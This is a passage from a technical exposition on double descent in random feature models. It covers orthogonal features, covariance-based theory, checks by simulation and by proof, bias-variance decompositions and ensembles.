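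The effect does not require random features. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) finds a sharp separability transition when the student uses p of the d input coordinates directly. Nonlinear features can also separate data that no hyperplane separates in the original d dimensions. According to *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019), this happens once p/d is a large enough constant.

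### Orthogonal projections

The eigenvalues t of FFᵀ/p are spread out when F has Gaussian entries. If F is instead built from orthogonal vectors, scaled so that the projected inputs have the same average size, all d eigenvalues equal 1 when p ≥ d. When p < d, p of them equal d/p and the others are zero. The Stieltjes transform is elementary, and

M = 1/(z + max(1, d/p)).

M is the average of t/(t + z) over the eigenvalues t. Because this function is concave, the average is largest, for a given z and mean eigenvalue, when the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. A Gaussian F amplifies some input directions and shrinks others almost to zero, and the noise-like nonlinear part of the features then obscures the weak directions.

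The gain from orthogonal features is easy to compute with unlimited data and no penalty, where z = b·d/p. With p = d sign features, orthogonal features capture 64% of the teacher's variance and Gaussian ones 48%. At p = 2d, they capture 78% and 70%. As p/d grows further, the eigenvalues of a Gaussian F also gather around 1, so both kinds of feature have the same kernel limit, but orthogonal features approach it faster. With n/d = 2, p = 2n, no penalty and clean labels, the regression error is 0.350 for orthogonal sign features and 0.427 for Gaussian ones, and the kernel limit for both is 0.122.

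With orthogonal features, the peak for the squared loss stays at p = n, but the separability threshold moves because these features carry more information about the labels. The table gives the threshold p/n for sign features and sign labels.

| n/d | Gaussian F | Orthogonal F |
|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.326 |
| 10 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.118 |

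Gerace and colleagues tested the orthogonal prediction with two deterministic matrices. Hadamard matrices, which have entries ±1 and orthogonal rows, and discrete cosine transforms both allow fast multiplication, so practitioners use them to speed up random features. Up to scaling, they have the same eigenvalues as a random orthogonal matrix, so the theory gives one curve for all three. The simulations used noiseless labels, d = 256 and n/d = 2, with ridge regression at λ = 10⁻⁸, logistic regression at λ = 10⁻⁴, and both again at the best penalty. The points for the two deterministic matrices fell on the theoretical curve, and orthogonal projections beat Gaussian ones throughout. For ridge regression without a penalty, Gaussian projections do better at p = 2n when the label noise Δ exceeds about 2, but both models are then worse than always predicting zero.

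### Feature maps described only by covariances

When Gaussian equivalence holds, the activation function and F matter only through the covariances they produce. Loureiro and colleagues therefore start from the covariances instead of the random feature model. They give the teacher and the student each a feature map, which can be random, hand-designed or learned, and treat the outputs of both maps as jointly Gaussian. The inputs to the theory are the covariance matrices of the teacher's and student's features, their cross-covariance, and the teacher's weights.

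Only three combinations of these enter the result: the variance ρ of the teacher's signal ν, the eigenvalues e_i of the student's covariance matrix, and the covariance a_i between ν and the student's features along the i-th eigenvector. In the present notation, the ten equations shrink to six,

V = (1/p) Σ e_i/(λ + V̂e_i),

M = m̂ Σ a_i²/(λ + V̂e_i),

Q = (1/p) Σ e_i (p m̂² a_i² + q̂ e_i)/(λ + V̂e_i)²,

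V̂ = (n/p) ⟨−∂h/∂ω⟩,

q̂ = (n/p) ⟨h²⟩,

m̂ = (n/p) ⟨h·(ν − Mω/Q)⟩/(ρ − M²/Q).

The sums run over the p eigenvectors. Random features are the special case in which the student's covariance is κ1²FᵀF/d + κ*²I. The random feature formulas don't need the coefficients a_i, because a random teacher has no preferred direction. For a learned feature map, the a_i measure how well its preferred directions align with the task.

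With the squared loss, we can predict the test error on a real dataset without knowing the teacher. Loureiro and colleagues show that every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels gives the same prediction, since ρ is then the mean squared label and the a_i come from the average of label times features. All the inputs to the equations can be estimated from the dataset, provided that the training set is only a small part of it.

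The first test on real images was ridge regression on MNIST, separating odd from even digits at λ = 0.01. It compared raw pixels, 1,953 random erf features, 1,953 features from a scattering transform (a fixed cascade of wavelet filters) and the kernel limit of the random features. The theory matched the test error of all four, including the position of the peaks. In the second test, the features came from a three-layer network with 2,352 hidden neurons per layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST to distinguish clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. The theory again followed the curves closely for feature maps taken after 0, 5, 50 and 200 epochs (passes through the data). The features became nearly redundant with training, and after 200 epochs their covariance matrix had rank 380. The interpolation peak lies where the linear system becomes invertible, so its position depends on the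 effective number of features rather than the nominal 2,352.

The predictions also matched experiments with the logistic loss when the images were synthetic. Loureiro and colleagues trained a generative network on CIFAR10 to turn 100 Gaussian numbers into a colour image, and labelled its images with a second network that had about 75% accuracy on the real task. Because the generator can produce any number of images, they could estimate the covariances from a million samples. Logistic regression on the features of a third network, taken at several stages of its training, followed the predicted curves. Early in training, those features gave a higher test error than the untrained random ones.

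The theory failed in three other tests:

- **Logistic regression on real CIFAR10.** The task was to separate animals from other objects in grey-scale images at λ = 0.01. The predicted curves missed the measured ones, though the same experiment with generated images worked. With 2,048 training images and 1,024 pixels, the distribution of the student's outputs deviated from the Gaussian prediction, most visibly in the tails.
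- **Classification error on MNIST.** The student was the same ridge regression whose squared error the theory had predicted well. Counting wrong signs instead of averaging squared errors was enough to break the agreement.
- **Training sets close to the size of the dataset.** For the digits 8 and 9, of which there are 7,000 examples, the theory predicts that the error vanishes as n approaches 7,000. The measured error levelled off. A linear teacher that reproduces the whole dataset is a rule that the student can learn perfectly, and the real rule is not.

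The first two failures have the same cause. Covariances are enough to determine the squared error of ridge regression, but the logistic loss and the number of wrong signs depend on the whole distribution of the outputs, which may not be Gaussian when the inputs are photographs.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies a family of losses that moves continuously away from the squared loss. Replacing the data with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance gives the correct performance at the squared loss, even though the student's outputs are visibly non-Gaussian, but it fails away from the squared loss. The paper also heuristically derives a correction, in which the output on a new input is approximately the sum of two independent parts. The first is the output of the average trained weight vector, whose distribution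 depends on the data and can be non-Gaussian. The second is Gaussian and comes from the fluctuations of the weights between training sets. A non-Gaussian theory therefore needs the distribution of the data along the average weight vector, in addition to the covariances. Wen and colleagues arrive at a similar correction for wide random feature models, in which only the directions that the teacher uses remain non-Gaussian.

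Learned features are harder to analyze because F depends on the data. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) follows the first-layer weights through a training update, which moves each neuron's weight vector from its random starting point along the label-weighted sum of the training inputs. For a fixed dataset, the weights are still Gaussian, but with extra variance in that direction. Averaged over datasets, their distribution is complicated, though a Gaussian with the same covariance approximates it well. For a linear teacher, the extra direction points partly along θ, so predicting the test error requires the coefficients a_i as well as the eigenvalues.

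## Checking a prediction by simulation and by proof

The replica derivation contains unproved steps, and its final equations are so long that mistakes are easy to miss, such as the two misprints in the published formulas for classification. Simulations can reveal errors from either source. Checking the equations in limits where a simpler argument gives the answer also catches many misprints, and derivations without replicas show in which cases the result does not depend on the unproved steps.

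### Simulating the model

For ridge regression the simulation takes a few lines of code. Fix n/d, p/d, λ and Δ, choose d between 200 and 256, and repeat these steps for about 30 random seeds:

1. Draw F, θ and n training inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries, and rescale θ so that ‖θ‖² = d.
2. Compute the features X and the noisy labels y, and solve (XᵀX/p + λI)ŵ = Xᵀy/√p. For p above n, the n × n system of the kernel form is cheaper.
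3. Measure the mean squared error on about 10,000 new labelled inputs.

Then plot the mean over seeds against the theory, with the standard error (the standard deviation across seeds divided by √30) as the error bar. A test set of 10,000 examples adds a sampling error of about 1.4% for each seed. Sign features don't need a test set, because both averages in the test error have exact expressions:

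⟨νŷ⟩ = √(2/π) Σ_i w_i f_i·θ/(‖f_i‖√(pd)),

⟨ŷ²⟩ = (2/(πp)) Σ_ij w_i w_j arcsin(f_i·f_j/(‖f_i‖‖f_j‖)).

The simulated problems can be small. Mei and Montanari used ReLU features with d = 100, n = 300 and 20 seeds, and their points already lie on the theoretical curve. Hu and Lu averaged 100 trials at d = 200 and n = 600.

The prediction can be checked on the training objective and the length of the weight vector as well as the test error, and a wrong formula is unlikely to match all three curves. Mei and Montanari prove limits for both the training objective and the weight length. In their example, ‖w‖²/d rises up to p = n, then falls and levels off, while the training error only decreases.

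If theory and simulation disagree, running the same code on the Gaussian features x_G helps locate the error. When the theory matches the simulation for x_G but not for the nonlinear features, either Gaussian equivalence fails or d is too small for it to hold. When the theory matches neither, the error is probably in the equations or the solver. Doubling d at fixed n/d and p/d separates finite-size effects from real errors, since only finite-size effects shrink as d grows.

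Simulations can also test claims that go beyond a theorem. Mei and Montanari's theorem covers targets with a nonlinear part only if that part is a random function. Mei and Montanari therefore simulated two fixed targets without noise, c₁ + (c₁² − 1)/2 and c₁ + c₁c₂/√2, where c₁ and c₂ are the first two input coordinates. Both nonlinear parts have variance 0.5. The error curves nearly coincided with the curve for the linear target c₁ with noise Δ = 0.5, as the theory predicts for random nonlinear parts.

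### Finite-size effects near the peak

Plain linear regression shows what to expect near p = n, because its mean error has an exact formula at finite size. For independent Gaussian inputs, no penalty and p below n − 1, the mean test error is

Δ(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

whereas the limit formula gives Δn/(n − p). With n = 400, the two are 2.005Δ and 2Δ at p = 200. At p = 380 they are 21Δ and 20Δ, and at p = 396 they are 133Δ and 100Δ. At p = 399 and p = 400 the exact mean is infinite, so an average over seeds never settles there, however many seeds one runs. A random feature student below the threshold behaves like an ordinary regression with extra noise, so similar deviations appear in its error curve.

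With a tiny penalty, the mean error is finite but hard to estimate by simulation. For sign features with n = p = 2d, clean labels and λ = 10⁻⁸, the saddle-point equations give an error of about 1,140. With p = 400, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/p is typically of order 1/p², about 10⁻⁶, so the penalty has almost no effect in most draws. The error then varies by a factor of ten or more between seeds, and a few nearly singular matrices X contribute much of the average. A penalty of 10⁻³ or more gives a stable comparison at the peak. Reporting the median as well shows whether a few seeds dominate the mean.

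The same example shows why it matters that Mei and Montanari's theorem takes λ to zero only after the size limit. When the size goes to infinity at fixed λ, many eigenvalues lie below λ, whereas usually none do in a simulation with λ = 10⁻⁸ and p = 400.

### Limits that any formula must reproduce

A very large penalty is the simplest test. The student's weights shrink to zero, so E must approach 1 + Δ. The first correction also needs no theory, because ŵ is then close to Xᵀy/(λ√p), with no matrix left to invert. Averaging directly gives

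E ≈ 1 + Δ − 2κ1²n/(dλ).

For sign features with n/d = 2 and λ = 100, the error should be about 0.025 below 1 + Δ.

With unlimited data, E must equal Δ plus the part of the teacher's variance that the best combination of features does not capture. The fraction that the best combination captures is the average of t/(t + b·d/p) over the eigenvalues t of FFᵀ/p, which can be computed for one large random F. For sign features with p = d, this fraction is 0.48. The test shows which definition of the parameter ζ to use from Mei and Montanari's paper, which defines it as κ1²/κ*² in one place and κ1/κ* in another. Only the second definition fits their formulas, and the first would give 0.57 here.

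At the other extreme, p/n → ∞, the formula must reduce to the error of kernel regression, which one can simulate without random features, using the kernel K(c, c′) directly. Mei and Montanari take this limit after d → ∞, so "infinitely wide" means that p is larger than any fixed multiple of d.

The ridgeless formulas below and above the threshold look different, but they must agree at the peak after each is multiplied by |1 − p/n|. For sign features with n/d = 2 and Δ = 0, the product is 0.307 at p = 0.99n and 0.306 at p = 1.01n, and both sides tend to 1 − h = 0.304 as p approaches n. A misprint in either formula would usually break this agreement.

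Another check is that as Δ grows without bound, the best student always outputs zero, so the best penalty must be large. One proposition in Mei and Montanari's paper reverses the inequalities and wrongly implies that a vanishing penalty is optimal at high noise, but the paper's text and plots are correct on this point.

A wrong formula can still have the right limits, so checking the limits does not confirm the formula between them. That requires simulations or a separate derivation.

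### A proof through a log-determinant

For the squared loss, ŵ is explicit and the test error is a sum of traces of random matrices. The label noise, for example, contributes

(Δ/p) tr[R Ω R XᵀX/p], with R = (XᵀX/p + λI)⁻¹ and Ω = κ1²FᵀF/d + κ*²I.

The eigenvalues of XᵀX do not determine this trace, because Ω and XᵀX have different eigenvectors. Mei and Montanari get around the difficulty with an identity from calculus. For symmetric matrices B, G and K,

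∂²/∂s∂t log det(B + sG + tK) = −tr(B⁻¹G B⁻¹K) at s = t = 0.

Like the noise term, the right-hand side has one matrix between two copies of an inverse. The whole test error therefore follows from derivatives of a log-determinant, so it is enough to find the limit of that log-determinant.

To keep products such as XᵀX out of the determinant, they work with a larger matrix of size p + n in which X appears only once per block:

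| | p feature columns | n example columns |
|---|---|---|
| **p feature rows** | s₁I + s₂FᵀF/d | Xᵀ/√d |
| **n example rows** | X/√d | t₁I + t₂CCᵀ/d |

The rows of C are the training inputs. A fifth parameter adds a multiple of the linear part of the features to X. If A is the resulting block matrix, the inverse of A − ξI contains (XᵀX/d − ξ²I)⁻¹ when all five parameters are zero, so setting ξ = i√(pλ/d) produces exactly the ridge penalty.

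The rest of the proof finds the limit of log det(A − ξI)/d in three steps.

1. Remove one feature, that is, one row and column of A. A standard formula expresses the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse through the removed column and the inverse of what remains. The removed column depends on the remaining matrix, since both contain the same inputs. Mei and Montanari therefore split every other vector into a part along the removed feature's weight vector and a part orthogonal to it. Nearly all the dependence sits in the first part, which changes the remaining matrix only by a term of low rank.
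2. Do the same for one training example. The two results form a pair of equations for two numbers, the average diagonal entries of the inverse in the feature block and in the example block.
3. Integrate over ξ to recover the log-determinant, whose derivative in ξ is minus the trace of the inverse.

The integral is an explicit function of the two numbers, and the pair of equations is the condition for this function to be stationary in both. Its derivatives with respect to the five parameters are therefore easy to compute. The replica calculation also ends with a function of a few scalars at a stationary point, but this derivation uses neither copies of the student nor a continuation in their number.

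The theorem requires the squared loss and a positive λ, with inputs and columns of F uniform on a sphere. The activation function must be weakly differentiable, which permits the kink of the ReLU but not the jump of the sign function. The theorem also assumes that κ0, κ1 and κ* are all nonzero, which, taken strictly, excludes odd functions such as tanh. Hu and Lu's universality theorem instead requires an odd function.

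### A proof for convex losses by Gaussian comparison

With the logistic loss there is no closed formula for ŵ, so there is no trace to compute. Loureiro and colleagues instead use an inequality by Yehoram Gordon that compares two random optimisation problems. It applies to Gaussian features, so the proof starts after Gaussian equivalence has been used to replace the random features with Gaussian ones.

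First, turn training into a min-max problem. A convex loss is the maximum of its tangent lines, so minimising the training objective over w amounts to

min over w, max over a, of a·Gw + ψ(w, a).

G is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians, the vector a has one entry per training example, w is the weights after a linear change of variables that absorbs the covariance of the features, and ψ contains the loss and the penalty. The labels also depend on G, but only along the teacher's direction. Treating that direction separately leaves a Gaussian matrix that is independent of the labels.

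Now replace the random matrix with two random vectors, e with n entries and e′ with p entries:

min over w, max over a, of ‖w‖ a·e + ‖a‖ w·e′ + ψ(w, a).

Let Φ be the optimal value of the original problem and φ that of the new one. Gordon's inequality states that, for every threshold τ,

P(Φ < τ) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ τ).

It rests on a comparison of covariances. Add ‖a‖‖w‖ times one more standard Gaussian number to a·Gw, which gives the two random expressions equal variances. For two choices (w, a) and (w′, a′), their covariances then differ by

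(‖a‖‖a′‖ − a·a′)(‖w‖‖w′‖ − w·w′).

Neither factor can be negative, and the product is zero when w = w′. Gordon showed that this ordering controls the min-max. The factor 2 comes from the extra Gaussian number.

If the problem is convex in w and concave in a, the opposite inequality, P(Φ > τ) ≤ 2P(φ ≥ τ), also holds. Then if φ concentrates on one value, Φ concentrates on the same value. Without convexity, only the first inequality remains.

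The new problem is much easier because w and a interact only through their lengths and a few scalar products. Once these are fixed, the n examples separate into n independent problems, each minimising ℓ(y, x) + (x − ω)²/(2V) over x. The same minimisation defines η in the replica calculation, and the stationarity conditions for the remaining scalars are the saddle-point equations.

The argument so far gives only the training objective. To get the test error, we restrict w to vectors whose test error differs from the predicted value by more than ε. If the minimum of the easy problem over this restricted set is strictly higher than its unrestricted minimum, Gordon's inequality implies a gap in the original problem too, so the test error of the trained weights must be within ε of the predicted value.

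Dhifallah and Lu's *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020) had already used this approach for the Gaussian version of the random feature model with a ridge penalty. Loureiro and colleagues extend it to their general covariance model and to convex penalties other than ridge. The loss need not be smooth, so their result covers the hinge loss. They also describe the distribution of the trained weights and bound the probability of a deviation larger than ε at finite size by (C/ε²)·exp(−cnε⁴). The constants C and c are unspecified, and the bound guarantees an accuracy of only about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The simulations at d = 200 match the prediction much more closely than that.

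### Free probability and the rescaled penalty

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, rederive the ridge formulas in a few lines with a tool for products of random matrices. For a matrix with eigenvalues e_i, let

f(λ) = average of e_i/(e_i + λ),

the fraction of directions that stand out above the penalty λ. The S-transform of the matrix is the number

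S = (1 − f)/(fλ),

regarded as a function of f. For the identity matrix it equals 1. If two large matrices are *free*, which roughly means that their eigenvectors have a random orientation relative to each other, the S-transform of their product is the product of their S-transforms at the same f.

A finite training set fits this description. With Gaussian features, the sample covariance XᵀX/n is the true covariance multiplied by a noise matrix W, the sample covariance of n vectors with p independent standard Gaussian entries. The S-transform of W is 1/(1 − (p/n)f). The product rule then gives

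(1 − f)/(fλ) = S_W · S_true, or S_true = (1 − f)/(f·λS_W).

The sample covariance with penalty λ has the same f as the true covariance with penalty λS_W. The randomness of the training set only enlarges the penalty.

A finite number of random features is a second source of multiplicative noise and brings a second factor of the same kind. The equation for λ from the replica solution has exactly this structure. In terms of the constant g that sets the learnability Λ/(Λ + g) of each kernel mode, it reads

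g = (λ/n) · 1/(1 − (d/n)u) · 1/(1 − (d/p)u).

The first factor comes from the finite sample and the second from the finite width, and the formula is symmetric in n and p. For sign features with n = p = 2d and λ = 0.01, each factor is 8.14, so the effective penalty is 66 times the nominal one. Substituting this penalty gives M = 0.658, the same value as the replica equations.

Without a penalty, the width factor diverges below the threshold and the sample factor above it, which keeps g above zero.

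The sample factor also equals 1 + V, where V is the replica parameter for how far the output on one example shifts to fit its label. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the square of this factor is the ratio of test error to training error, which is the relation E/(1 + V)² found earlier. This gives one more check for a simulation. Let T be the trace of the matrix X(XᵀX + pλI)⁻¹Xᵀ, which turns labels into fitted values. Then

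E ≈ (mean squared training error)/(1 − T/n)²,

and the right-hand side involves no teacher, no κ's and no test data.

The S-transform can be used to check the replica steps independently, but not Gaussian equivalence, which Atanasov and colleagues list as the first of their three principles. This check also requires the squared loss.

### Guarantees at finite size

A practitioner has one dataset of fixed size, and a limit theorem alone does not bound the error of the prediction there. Some recent proofs do. They look for a *deterministic equivalent*, a fixed matrix that can replace a random one inside any normalised trace. For the inverse in ridge regression,

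(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (λ′/λ)(Ω + λ′I)⁻¹, with λ′ = λS_W,

and a non-asymptotic theorem bounds the difference for given n.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) prove such a result for ridge regression with random features in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. The approximation depends on the eigenvalues of the feature map, and the bound on its relative error does not depend on the dimension of the feature space. The theorem assumes that the features satisfy a concentration property.

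Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, cover any network in which only the last layer is trained, with or without artificial training examples. They remove one training example, show that the inverse matrix hardly changes, and require the full and reduced versions to agree. This gives a fixed-point equation and an error bound in terms of λ and n. The inputs need not be Gaussian, provided that smooth functions of them fluctuate little. The features must change at a bounded rate with the input, which again excludes the sign function but allows the ReLU. Since the theorem uses the covariances of the actual nonlinear features, it doesn't need Gaussian equivalence as a separate step.

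### Which cases have a proof

Sign features are the most obvious case without a proof. Smooth functions such as erf(au) approach the sign function as a grows, and their constants κ1 and κ* approach its constants. Hu and Lu's theorem covers every finite a, so the formula for sign features is very plausible. A proof would still have to justify taking a to infinity after the size limit.

Hu and Lu expect most of their argument to carry over to structured matrices F, but they identify one technical difficulty that prevents the extension. Gerace and colleagues warn that replica symmetry may break for non-convex losses. The table sorts the cases by the support they have from these results, the latest of which is from 2026.

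| Loss | Features and data | Support for the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, λ > 0 | ReLU and similar σ, random F, inputs on a sphere | Theorem (Mei and Montanari) |
| Squared, λ > 0 | Frozen features that vary at a bounded rate, inputs not necessarily Gaussian | Theorem with a bound at finite n (Morisset and colleagues) |
| Any convex loss | Gaussian features with known covariances | Theorem (Loureiro and colleagues) |
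| Smooth convex, λ > 0 | Odd smooth σ such as tanh, Gaussian F and inputs | Theorem (Hu and Lu combined with Loureiro and colleagues) |
| Maximum margin | Random features | Theorem (Montanari and colleagues) |
| Squared, λ = 0 at finite size | Random features | Conjecture of Mei and Montanari, simulations |
| Squared or logistic | Sign features | Replica formula, simulations |
| Logistic | Hadamard or cosine matrices F | Replica formula, simulations |
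| Non-convex | Random features | Replica formula, possibly with broken replica symmetry |

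## Splitting the error into bias and sources of variance

Without a penalty, adding features beyond p = n lowers the test error only by making the student's output vary less between random draws. This variation comes from the noise in the training labels, the feature matrix F and the training inputs. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) calculated how much error each source contributes.

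### Averaging out one source at a time

Fix a new input c. The prediction ŷ for it depends on all three sources, and d'Ascoli and colleagues average them out in a fixed order:

1. Average ŷ over the label noise. The variance that disappears is the noise variance.
2. Average the result over F. The variance that disappears is the feature variance. They call it initialisation variance, because F plays the role of a neural network's random starting weights.
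3. Average the result over the training inputs. The variance that disappears is the sampling variance.

This leaves a fixed function of c. The bias is the mean squared distance between this function and the teacher's signal ν. The test error E is the sum of the bias, the three variances and the noise Δ of the new label, though d'Ascoli and colleagues leave out Δ.

The square of an average equals the average product of two independent draws. Each variance therefore comes from comparing two students, with outputs ŷ and ŷ′ for the same new input, that share part of their randomness. As before, let Q = ⟨ŷ²⟩ and M = ⟨νŷ⟩, and define

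Q₁ = ⟨ŷŷ′⟩ for students that share F and the training inputs but have independent label noise,

Q₂ = ⟨ŷŷ′⟩ for students that share only the training inputs,

Q₃ = ⟨ŷŷ′⟩ for students that share nothing.

The noise variance is then Q − Q₁, the feature variance is Q₁ − Q₂, and the sampling variance is Q₂ − Q₃. The bias is 1 − 2M + Q₃. The inputs and the columns of F have no preferred direction, so the fully averaged prediction must be a multiple of the teacher's signal, Mν. Hence Q₃ = M², and the bias is (1 − M)².

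### Replicas for inverse matrices

Q₁ and Q₂ take more work to compute because the ridge weights contain the inverse of A = XᵀX/p + λI, so a product of two predictions contains two random inverses. The earlier replica computation averaged a logarithm, but here d'Ascoli and colleagues use replicas to write each inverse as a Gaussian integral.

If a vector η has a Gaussian density proportional to exp(−½ η·Aη), then ⟨η_i η_j⟩ = (A⁻¹)_ij. Computing this average means dividing by the normalisation Z = ∫ exp(−½ η·Aη) dη, which depends on the data and makes the average over datasets difficult. But 1/Z is the limit of Z^(r−1) as r → 0, and for integer r the power Z^(r−1) is an integral over r − 1 more copies of η. Therefore

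(A⁻¹)_ij = lim (r → 0) ∫ dη¹…dηʳ η¹_i η¹_j exp(−½ Σ_a η^a·Aη^a),

and there is nothing left to divide by. The calculation then has three steps.

1. Replace the features with their Gaussian equivalents and average over the new input. For two students with the same F, the features have covariance κ1²FᵀF/d + κ*²I. For students with independent matrices F and F′, the cross-covariance is only κ1²FᵀF′/d, because their nonlinear parts behave like independent noise.
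2. Insert the integral for both inverses. The exponent is quadratic in the training features, so the averages over the inputs, the nonlinear noise and F are all Gaussian integrals.
3. Express the result through the overlaps η^a·η^b/p and the matching overlaps of the vectors Fη^a, and find the saddle point with a replica-symmetric ansatz.

At the saddle point the overlaps between different copies are zero, and so is the quantity to be averaged. In the earlier computation all copies of the student lay close to the same trained weights ŵ, but the copies of η have mean zero and are independent for a given A. The answer lies in the fluctuations of their overlap, since

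p ⟨(η¹·η²/p)²⟩ = tr(A⁻²)/p.

The fluctuation is small, but the prefactor p makes it non-negligible. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore expand to second order around the saddle point, and their final formulas contain 4 × 4 matrices of second derivatives. One cross term has a minus sign in the appendix that states the results but a plus sign in the appendix that derives them, so it is worth testing any code for these formulas against a simulation.

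In the ridgeless limit the terms are much shorter. With p above n and h = H(n/d), they are

bias = (1 − h)²,

sampling variance = (1 − h)² · (d/n)h²/(1 − (d/n)h²),

feature variance = (1 − h) · n/(p − n),

noise variance = Δ · [(d/n)h²/(1 − (d/n)h²) + n/(p − n)].

Below the threshold, M = H(p/d) replaces h in the first two formulas, the noise variance is Δp/(n − p), and the feature variance is the rest of the error.

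For sign features with n/d = 2 and clean labels, the bias is 0.093 and the sampling variance is 0.030 at every width above the threshold. Together they make up the kernel limit of 0.122. The remaining error comes from the random features and is 0.30 at p = 2n.

### Which terms diverge

d'Ascoli and colleagues plotted the four terms for ReLU features with n = d and Δ = 1. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the noise and feature variances diverge at p = n and then decrease. The bias and the sampling variance stay finite. They have a kink at p = n and are constant beyond it. A penalty of λ = 0.1 smooths out both the divergence and the kink.

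In the ridgeless formulas, the kink occurs because M depends on the smaller of n and p, and the factor n/(p − n) produces both the divergence and the 1/p decay at large width. For ReLU with n = d, the bias plateaus at about 0.20 and the sampling variance at about 0.09. The noise variance never falls below about 0.44Δ, because an infinitely wide student still fits part of the label noise.

According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the student at p = n overfits both the noise in the labels and the nonlinear part of the features, which is deterministic but acts as noise because it can't be learned from so few samples.

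To check the replica steps, d'Ascoli and colleagues evaluated the random matrices numerically at d = 200 and found excellent agreement with the formulas. This check used the Gaussian version of the model and so did not test Gaussian equivalence. To test that, they also trained true random feature models at d = 200. The mean errors matched the theory, but the scatter between runs was visibly larger.

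### Why another calculation finds a peak in the bias

Mei and Montanari report that both the variance and the bias diverge at the threshold. Their result differs from that of d'Ascoli and colleagues because the two papers define bias differently. Mei and Montanari average the prediction only over the label noise, so their bias also includes the variance from the random features and the sampling of the training data. Without label noise, the whole error counts as bias, including the peak.

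Their convention is common. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) notes that many papers call the signal part of the error bias and the noise part variance, although the fitted weights vary between datasets even without noise. *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) makes a similar complaint about non-standard definitions. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) uses yet another convention and averages over the random features alone. The same student, with sign features, n/d = 2, p = 2n and clean labels, then has three different biases:

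| Average the prediction over | Bias | Variance | Convention of |
|---|---|---|---|
| label noise | 0.427 | 0 | Mei and Montanari |
| F | 0.122 | 0.304 | *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* |
| label noise, F and training inputs | 0.093 | 0.334 | d'Ascoli and colleagues |

Whether to average over F depends on what F represents. For a user who draws one F and keeps it, an average over F doesn't describe any result they will get, and d'Ascoli and colleagues accept Mei and Montanari's definition in that case. When F represents a network's random initial weights, it is another source of randomness, and only an average over all the sources gives a bias that measures the limits of the model itself.

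In this model, that bias never increases with width, but it can in other models. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a random feature model of diffusion, a method for generating data, and finds that the bias falls steadily with width in one setting, while in another it reaches a minimum, rises again and then levels off.

### Averaging several networks

The feature variance is also the part of the error that an ensemble can reduce. Such an ensemble averages the predictions of K students trained on the same data, each with its own F. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) compares this design to deep ensembles, whose networks also share the training set and differ in their random initialization.

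In the squared average of K predictions, K terms pair a student with itself and K(K − 1) terms pair two different students. The part of the error that depends on F therefore shrinks by a factor K. For p above n and no penalty,

E = [(1 − h)² + Δ]/(1 − (d/n)h²) + (1/K) · [n/(p − n)] · (1 − h + Δ).

As K → ∞, the second term vanishes and the error equals the kernel limit for all p above n. Above this threshold, averaging infinitely many students therefore gives the same error as making one student infinitely wide. In the running example with p = 2n, the error is 0.427 for one student, 0.153 for ten and 0.122 for infinitely many.

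With a fixed total number of features, one wide student usually does better than the average of two narrower ones. Averaging two students with 2n features each gives an error of 0.274, while one student with 4n features has an error of 0.224. Near the threshold, averaging two narrower students is better. Doubling the width of a student with p = n/2 moves it onto the peak, whereas averaging two such students reduces the error from 1.04 to 0.68. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern for ReLU features when they varied n at fixed width.

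They also point out that ensembling takes less computation than widening the model, since training requires inverting a p × p matrix, which takes time proportional to p³. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the computation by eight, while training a second student only doubles it. This advantage largely disappears when p exceeds n, because solving the n × n system of the kernel form then takes less computation.

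Below the threshold an infinite ensemble does not reach the kernel limit. It behaves like kernel regression with an additional ridge penalty,

κ1² · [(1 − M)/M] · (n − p)/d,

which grows like n/p for narrow students. For sign features with n/d = 2 and p = n/2 it is about 0.70. With clean labels this penalty is harmful and leaves an error of 0.31 instead of 0.12. With noisy labels it can help. For sign features with n = d and Δ = 1, an infinite ensemble has an error of 1.62 at p = 0.7n and 1.65 at every width above n, so the best ensemble consists of students with fewer features than samples. d'Ascoli and colleagues report the same shift for ReLU features when K is large and the data are few or noisy.

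A related method splits the data into K parts and trains one student on each. The label noise then averages out too, but each student has less data. In the kernel limit of the running example, splitting the data in two changes the error from 0.122 + 1.32Δ to 0.313 + 1.15Δ, which lowers the error only if Δ exceeds about 1.1.

d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the ensembling test on trained networks. These had five layers and classified CIFAR10 images, compressed to ten numbers each, by whether the class number was odd or even. A scaling factor kept the weights near their starting values, the *lazy* regime, in which a network behaves like a random feature model. The error of an average over 20 networks was then roughly flat beyond the threshold, as predicted. With a weaker constraint, the averaged error had a minimum near the threshold and rose beyond it. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that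 these networks benefit from learning features, which the random feature model cannot do.

### The order of averaging matters

Ensembling over F removes the divergence of both the feature variance and the noise variance. If the noise variance depended only on the noise, changing F should not affect it. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trace the problem to the order of averaging.

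Suppose that a prediction is the product of two independent random signs. Averaging over either sign gives zero, so the variance comes entirely from their interaction. Averaging over the signs one at a time, however, makes all the variance appear to come from whichever sign is averaged first.

The source of variance blamed for the peak in the test error also depends on the order of averaging. In an experimental paper, Neal and colleagues averaged over the initial weights first and called the variance this removed "variance due to optimization". This is the part that diverges in the random feature model. Averaging over the data first would make the divergent part "variance due to sampling".

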